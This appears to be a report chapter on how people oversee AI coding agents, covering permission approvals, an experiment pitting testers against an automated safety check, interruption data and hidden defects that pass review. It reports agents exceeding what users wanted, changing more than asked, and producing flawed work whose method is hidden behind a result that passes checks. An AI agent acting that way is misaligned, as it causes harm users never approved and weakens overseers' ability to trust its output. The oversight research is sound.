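A software agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands and changing code. Most of the AI outputs discussed so far have no effect until someone acts on them, but an agent can delete a database before anyone has seen a result. Small risks also add up over a long job. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a job takes 500 actions, about 39% of jobs will include at least one harmful action.

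An overseer can check an agent at four points, and a fault that is obvious at one may be invisible at the others.

| What the overseer does | What they are well placed to catch | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the plan | A misunderstood goal or a poor approach | Departures from the plan once work starts |
| Approves single actions | A dangerous command, before it runs | Whether the actions together serve the goal |
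| Watches and interrupts | An agent that is stuck or going off course | Fast steps, and errors that look like normal progress |
| Inspects the result | Faults in the finished work | Harm already done, and actions that leave no trace in the result |

Suppose an agent opens a file of passwords while fixing a login page. The finished code would look the same if it had never touched the file, so only someone approving or watching its actions could notice. But that person would struggle to tell from individual requests whether the agent was fixing the right page.

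A correct result can also hide a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but it used a single fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's numerical check. The researchers found the error only when they looked at how the agent had worked. Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical, though. In one example Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

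### What developers do before, during and after a job

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, limited what the agent could do and listed things it must never delete. Then they worked out a plan with the agent. They broke large jobs into small pieces that were easier to check, and some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. Passi and Singh call this preparation "steering". A test that gives every participant the same recorded job leaves out steering, so it doesn't measure how well overseers prevent errors.

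The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They put more effort into reviewing the result, which they found hard because they had not written the code. Each correction also meant reading all of it again, in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, they took four shortcuts:

- judging the work by the plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it
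- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code and the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice an error by chance. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. People who give agents longer jobs may need to watch them more.

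*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these users, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked it to (51%). Only 34% gave a risky command as a reason.

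A test of code review is weak evidence about how well the same people approve an agent's actions, because people who review code carefully may not take the same care over actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

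Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people review actions more carefully either. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible.

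### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can request its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company thinks many users approve the requests by reflex.

That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, for the same reason that an override rate cannot measure an overseer's skill. Suppose users approve 970 of 1,000 requests and reject 30. If exactly 30 requests were harmful, the users may have caught all of them or none. If 100 were harmful, at least 70 got through. In general,

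highest possible catch rate = share of requests rejected ÷ share of requests that are harmful

If more than 3% of requests are harmful, a 3% rejection rate means that some harmful requests were approved. Otherwise, the share of harmful requests caught could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Anthropic does not report what share of requests are harmful, but expects that most are for safe, routine commands.

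The rejected plans are encouraging because they show that users are willing to say no. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

The 97% also leaves out actions that users never saw. 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. If people mostly silence requests they consider routine, the remaining ones may be riskier than average, which would make a 97% approval rate more worrying.

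### People compared with an automated check

In "auto mode", a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic used planted errors to compare this with manual approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The second model checked the same commands.

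| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% and the automated check caught 89.0%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added only about half a percentage point to the automated check, and perhaps less in practice, since people may check less when they know software is also checking.

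Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation is a plausible cause, but the drop could also occur because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by placing the dangerous request at a random point in sessions long enough for everyone to reach it.

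The study doesn't settle how well people protect their own projects, where a mistake would affect them. It also gives no false override rate for either side. The best available figures for the automated check come from an earlier version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

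In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still recommends such review for important changes to live systems.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded sessions that the company's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and the percentages depend on how many sessions the system flagged. For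 example, if serious harm occurred in 24 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the system caught all 24 by flagging 380 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Rates per 10,000 sessions, flagged or not, would avoid this problem.

The evidence is fairly strong that clicking through requests, as most of the testers did, is a poor safeguard. It does not show that an automated check is better than an attentive engineer who reviews a few risky actions a day.

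### More automatic approval, but more interruptions too

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

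One reading is that experienced users have become complacent because they have seen the agent succeed many times, and no longer want to look at each step. On this reading, they interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong, or because interrupting is the only way left to stop an action they would once have refused. Anthropic favours the other reading, that experienced users target their attention better: they ignore routine steps, watch the work as a whole and have a better sense of when to step in.

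The reasons for interrupting fit either reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions therefore have little to do with catching errors. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have grown partly because users discovered the setting.

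To decide between the readings, someone would have to find out how many errors users did not interrupt. With made-up numbers:

| Per 100 turns | New users | Experienced users, if complacent | Experienced users, if better targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a serious error | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that an interruption stopped | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of errors stopped | 40% | 25% | 80% |

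Experts could mark the errors in a random sample of interrupted and uninterrupted turns, and compare users with different amounts of experience on tasks of similar difficulty. They should also record how soon after the error each interruption came. Following the same people over time would be better still, because users who reach 750 sessions and those who give up after ten may have differed from the start.

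Independent data show that a study counting only interruptions would miss most of the ways users push back. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they waited for the agent to stop and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

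Baumann and colleagues also found a possible sign of complacency. When the agent wrote virtually all the code that went into the project, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Users may have kept more because the agent's work was better or because they checked it less closely. But the code from those sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line, which suggests that better work was not the whole explanation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the projects may have differed in other ways and an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses.

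### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience, worried about subtle bugs that pass review of finished work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a hidden defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and visibly failed the checks in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

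Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so an organisation can't use confidence to decide which work to review again. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed.

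Most people did check the agent's work, but their checks often could not have exposed the defect.

| How far participants got | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

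Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, where people ran a general check or asked the agent to review its own work. An interface could help by listing the requirements that no test has covered.

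After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap, so the improvement may partly reflect suspicion of the test. Visible failures also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result may not replicate.

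Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, a high rate for a modern agent, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. But professionals who know their own code may do better than these participants, most of whom rated their Python as intermediate. The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% would have been quite different with another set of defects.

### A test for agent oversight

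A good test would cover all four points at which an overseer can check an agent, and the preparation before it starts. Participants should be ordinary users, both new and experienced, working on an isolated copy of their own project under their usual deadlines. The testers would then take these steps:

1. **Let people prepare.** Half the participants write their own instructions, set permissions and revise the plan, while the rest use the default settings. Comparing how many errors the agent makes by itself in each half shows how much steering prevents.
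2. **Randomly assign people to configurations.** One group approves every action, another approves the plan and then watches, a third sees only the actions that an automated check finds doubtful, and a fourth reviews only the result. Testers could add a group with check-ins at key milestones, which 11 of the 21 users in *Hedwig* preferred. They should also run the automated check alone, to see what the person adds.
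3. **Plant one fault of each type.** Each participant oversees about 20 jobs, four of which contain a planted fault, at random points in the series.
4. **Record what happens to each fault.** Testers note whether the participant noticed it, whether they stopped it before it took effect and whether the final work was right. They also count the harmless actions that people blocked, and ask how confident people are.

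| Planted fault | Where an overseer has the best chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| The plan solves the wrong problem | Approving the plan |
| The agent asks to delete data that the task does not involve | Approving single actions |
| The agent drops part of the agreed plan midway | Watching |
| The code passes its tests but breaks a stated requirement | Inspecting the result |

Results for each type of fault matter more than the average. A group that must approve each action might catch most of the deletions but few of the broken requirements. A company that knew this could combine two kinds of check instead of picking the one with the best overall score.

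Testers need about 130 independent faults in each configuration to have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 14% from one of 28%. If each person sees four faults and the correlation between one person's results (ρ) is 0.2, that takes about 52 people per configuration. But each person sees each type of fault only once, so measuring the catch rate for each type separately takes about 130 people per configuration, or 520 across all four configurations. That is too many for most companies that use agents, but about half the number Anthropic recruited to test a single type of fault.
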